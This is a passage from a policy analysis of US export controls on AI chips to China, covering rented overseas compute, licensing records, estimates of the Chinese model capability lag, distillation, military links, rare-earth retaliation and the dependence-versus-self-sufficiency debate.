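Rented capacity matters more for training leading models than its share of China's total computing power implies. It makes up about a fifth of the total but a third of the computing power in clusters large enough to train those models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Chinese companies have already lost some of this capacity. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia and suspended talks on other deals, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Shortly before the November rule, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

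Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November show that Chinese companies wanted many more chips than the United States approved. In about six months, suppliers applied to ship them 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. At $20,000 each, 3.4 million chips would cost $68 billion, two-thirds of what Goldman Sachs expected China's largest internet companies to invest in 2026, so some applications were probably speculative or overlapping. ByteDance and Alibaba also sought 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-east Asia, about as much as China's whole rented pool. BIS returned those applications without a decision.

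Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's total computing capacity to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with rented capacity growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. Rentals would have supplied more than 40 per cent of the growth. If the rule ended all rentals and nothing replaced them, China would have about 6 million, a third less than forecast but 30 per cent more than in October 2026.

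The rule will not block all rented capacity, but ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth it blocks will set back China's supply of computing power for training by a little over a month by the end of 2028. How much it blocks depends on how many licences BIS grants, how well BIS polices intermediaries and how broadly it reads the exemption for recommendation systems.

### How far behind Chinese models are

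Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Other measures give similar results.

| Measure | Models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
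| DeepSeek's own report | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Open-weight models, 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 5 and 4 months |

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between US and Chinese AI is growing. CAISI's report on DeepSeek shows a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one at the time, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The UK's AISI found that the gap had narrowed on hacking tasks, although its 2025 figure covers open-weight models from any country.

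A lag measured in months also varies with release dates. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July 2025, and the models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released between September and December scored about the same. Over those months the best American score rose from 147 to 154. OpenAI's o3, released in April, was still slightly ahead of all the Chinese models in December, though within the margin of error. So the lag grew by about a month every month, and one strong Chinese release could have cut it sharply.

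Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) notes that Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap at 2.7 per cent on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. That figure compares a rating of 1,503 for the American model with 1,464 for the Chinese one. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Someone asking everyday questions might hardly notice the difference, and it is a poor guide to how the models compare on difficult work such as hacking or research.

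### What the lag would have been without the controls

After four years of controls, China's lag is only six or seven months, but this doesn't show how much the controls have held it back, because nobody can observe what the lag would have been if China could have bought chips freely. Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first chip rule, so it has no figure from before the controls to compare with.

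One reason for the narrow gap is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress calculated that a sixteenfold advantage in training power would normally give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that unauthorised distillation removes roughly half of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have disrupted such efforts by Chinese developers. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation.

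Those numbers allow a crude estimate of what the controls have done. Suppose that the lag grows in proportion to the logarithm of the American advantage in training power, R, and that distillation always wins back half:

lag in months = 6.5 × log R ÷ log 16

At the present ratio of 16 in training power, the lag is 6.5 months. China used to provide 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, about twice its present share of the world's AI computing power. If free trade had doubled China's training power, the ratio would be 8 and the lag 4.9 months. If it had quadrupled China's training power, the lag would be about 3.3 months. By this formula, the controls account for somewhere between one and a half and three months of the gap. The formula is only an illustration, and it ignores the chips that American companies would have lost to Chinese bidders during the shortage.

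By the same arithmetic, a delay in chips does not cause an equal delay in models. Losing all rented capacity would cut China's training power by a third, but this would add less than a month to the lag, or about two months without any distillation. The formula treats China as one developer, however, and a single laboratory that lost most of its chips at once could fall much further behind.

Timing also makes the controls' effect hard to see. In the year after the first rule, Nvidia could still legally sell the slightly weakened A800 and H800, and its sales to China exceeded $9 billion, as Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress in 2025. DeepSeek said it used H800s to train the models that startled investors in January 2025. If that is true, which Allen questioned, the models' success is better evidence about the loose 2022 rule than about the tighter 2023 one.

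China's persistent lag in AI does not prove that the controls have worked. When DeepSeek released V4, Chris McGuire argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the model showed the American lead holding and the controls working. The lead did hold, but money could explain much of it. Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts, a ratio close to the sevenfold gap in chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Kyle Chan told Congress in April that Chinese start-ups were short of computing power because of limited capital as well as the controls.

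Unrestricted access to chips doesn't guarantee a good model. The French company Mistral could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford, yet its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, when Alibaba's latest Qwen3 scored 139.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

The best evidence that the controls constrain Chinese companies, and that money is not their only limit, is what those companies do and say when they cannot get chips. They applied for millions of H200s, and they have paid smugglers well above the list price. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts in November that the new restrictions would slow the training of its Hunyuan models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects his company's shortage to get worse over the next two years. Both executives had some reason to blame Washington for slow progress, but they also had a reason to reassure investors.

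Smaller companies are more exposed. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, and one of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot told VOA that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas capacity. Ivan Su of the research firm Morningstar called stalling "an existential risk" for laboratories without other income, because they need new models to raise money.

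Chip shortages have limited Chinese companies' ability to run models as well as train them. In July 2025 Moonshot acknowledged complaints that its new Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The article suggests that Chinese companies publish their weights partly for this reason, since customers can then run the models on other companies' chips. If so, the controls' success in denying China chips has helped create the open-weight models that foreign users now choose over American ones, and has contributed to a loss of American influence abroad.

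### Military use

BIS justifies the controls mainly by citing military risk, and there is some evidence that Chinese military organisations want American chips. In January 2024 Reuters reported, citing tender documents, that military bodies, state research institutes and universities in China had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. The US Justice Department has described H200-class chips as "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*.

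According to the House records, Nvidia applied in April 2026 to sell 40,800 H200s to the Hong Kong subsidiary of Century Litong. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), a partisan account that draws on an investigation by the New York Times and the research firm Strider Technologies, reports that Century Litong's owner also controls a maker of parts for Chinese radars and missiles. Century Litong runs a supercomputing centre in Shanghai that it leases from AVIC, the state aerospace and defence group. These links do not show how the chips would have been used. The Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties is even weaker evidence of military use, because it includes a carmaker and the owner of China's largest messaging app.

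China has smuggled in several hundred thousand chips, so if its army needs a few thousand, it can probably get them. The controls are therefore unlikely to have kept any particular weapons programme from getting the computing power it needed. If they have military value, it comes from slowing the whole industry that the armed forces draw on, and so depends on how many months the controls have set back Chinese models, which is uncertain.

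### Revenue, software and conditions

Critics of the controls list lost revenue as the first cost, since sales to China would pay for American research. The chip shortage has protected Nvidia from this loss so far, but the argument is stronger for companies that don't have a waiting list of buyers.

The damage to Nvidia's position in software is harder to measure. Most Chinese developers still write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it expensive to use other companies' chips. Each laboratory that rewrites its code for Huawei's chips reduces that dependence and improves Huawei's tools for the next customer. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) noted that developers had begun to run strong Chinese models on Huawei and Cambricon chips and to train some on domestic hardware. DeepSeek has since been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's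 Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If DeepSeek succeeds, V5 will be the first strong sign that Chinese hardware can train a leading model.

Defenders of the controls can reply that the US government gains little from Chinese engineers writing for CUDA. Their use of it has never let the US government stop a Chinese model, and the Chinese government was funding alternatives long before 2022. The software of the dozen or so Chinese chipmakers is also incompatible, so developers who leave CUDA are not yet joining a single rival standard. Losing them matters more if Huawei's software becomes good enough to attract developers in third countries, but Huawei's few foreign sales do not yet suggest that it will.

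A licensed sale also lets Washington attach conditions. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reports that the January 2026 rule required the exporter to show that the sale would not deprive American customers, the buyer to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. Smuggled chips come with no conditions, and officials do not know who has them. But the conditions on licensed sales work only if they are properly checked, and every Nvidia and AMD application in the House records rated the risk of diversion as "low", including the one for Century Litong's subsidiary.

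Renting gives Washington firmer control than selling, because the chips stay outside China and the data centre's owner can disconnect a customer. The critics' argument for attaching conditions therefore fits rentals, which the November rule restricts, better than sales of the H200. BIS could keep some of this control by licensing rentals on condition that they are monitored, since it will review applications case by case.

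### Rare earths and other retaliation

China has answered American measures with export controls of its own. In August 2023 it began to require licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and sensors. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025, after President Trump's new tariffs, it began to require licences for seven rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, drones and missiles. Some carmakers had to stop production. That October, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, China announced that its rules would also cover foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Each government then suspended its new rule for a year.

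That exchange is the critics' best evidence, because Beijing got Washington to shelve an export control. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also linked the return of H20 sales in July 2025 to the deal on magnets. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some former officials objected that earlier administrations had refused to bargain over such rules. The United States uses Chinese rare earths in its fighter aircraft, so it may not be able to tighten its controls whenever it likes.

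The chip controls did not cause all of this, though. China introduced the rare-earth licences of April 2025 in response to tariffs, and it would have kept its power over rare earths even if Washington had sold it every chip it wanted. The limits on Nvidia's best chips also remained in place after the bargaining. China's own restrictions can lead others to fill the gap too, as when foreign suppliers appeared and foreign industries innovated after it cut rare-earth quotas in 2010. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so the threat of withholding rare earths remains strong in a short confrontation.

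### A dependent rival or a self-sufficient one

The most serious argument against the controls is that they do slow China down, but that this is the wrong goal. If China runs on American chips, its own chipmakers get fewer orders, and Washington can threaten to cut off supply in a crisis, when the threat would matter most. Dependence may also discourage a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. On this view, the controls give up lasting leverage over China in return for a temporary delay. Chan, who expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, told VOA that the shift to domestic hardware could make China's industry less vulnerable over time. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's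 AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025.

That 90 per cent is a share of the market and does not show how large the market will be. If China can get few foreign chips, its own makers could supply nearly all the chips sold there while Chinese companies still get far fewer than they want. In McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's later forecast, Huawei also falls further behind Nvidia by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Neither forecast covers the 2030s.

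It is also doubtful that China would have stayed dependent on American chips. Beijing set its targets for domestic chips before the controls, and in 2026 it mostly refused the H200s that Washington offered. Threatening to cut China off would also become less effective, because chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working for years. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles. In the meantime, the sales would have helped Chinese laboratories. When Washington was considering whether to allow H200 sales, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese laboratories with enough of the chips could build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones for roughly 50 per cent more money.

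The disagreement is largely about when the advantage matters most. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that tighter controls now could secure a commanding American lead by 2028. If AI leadership is decided in the next two years, delaying China by even a few months could matter more than having leverage over it in 2035. If the rivalry lasts for decades, the effect of the delay will fade, but China will still have a chip industry that can manage without Nvidia.
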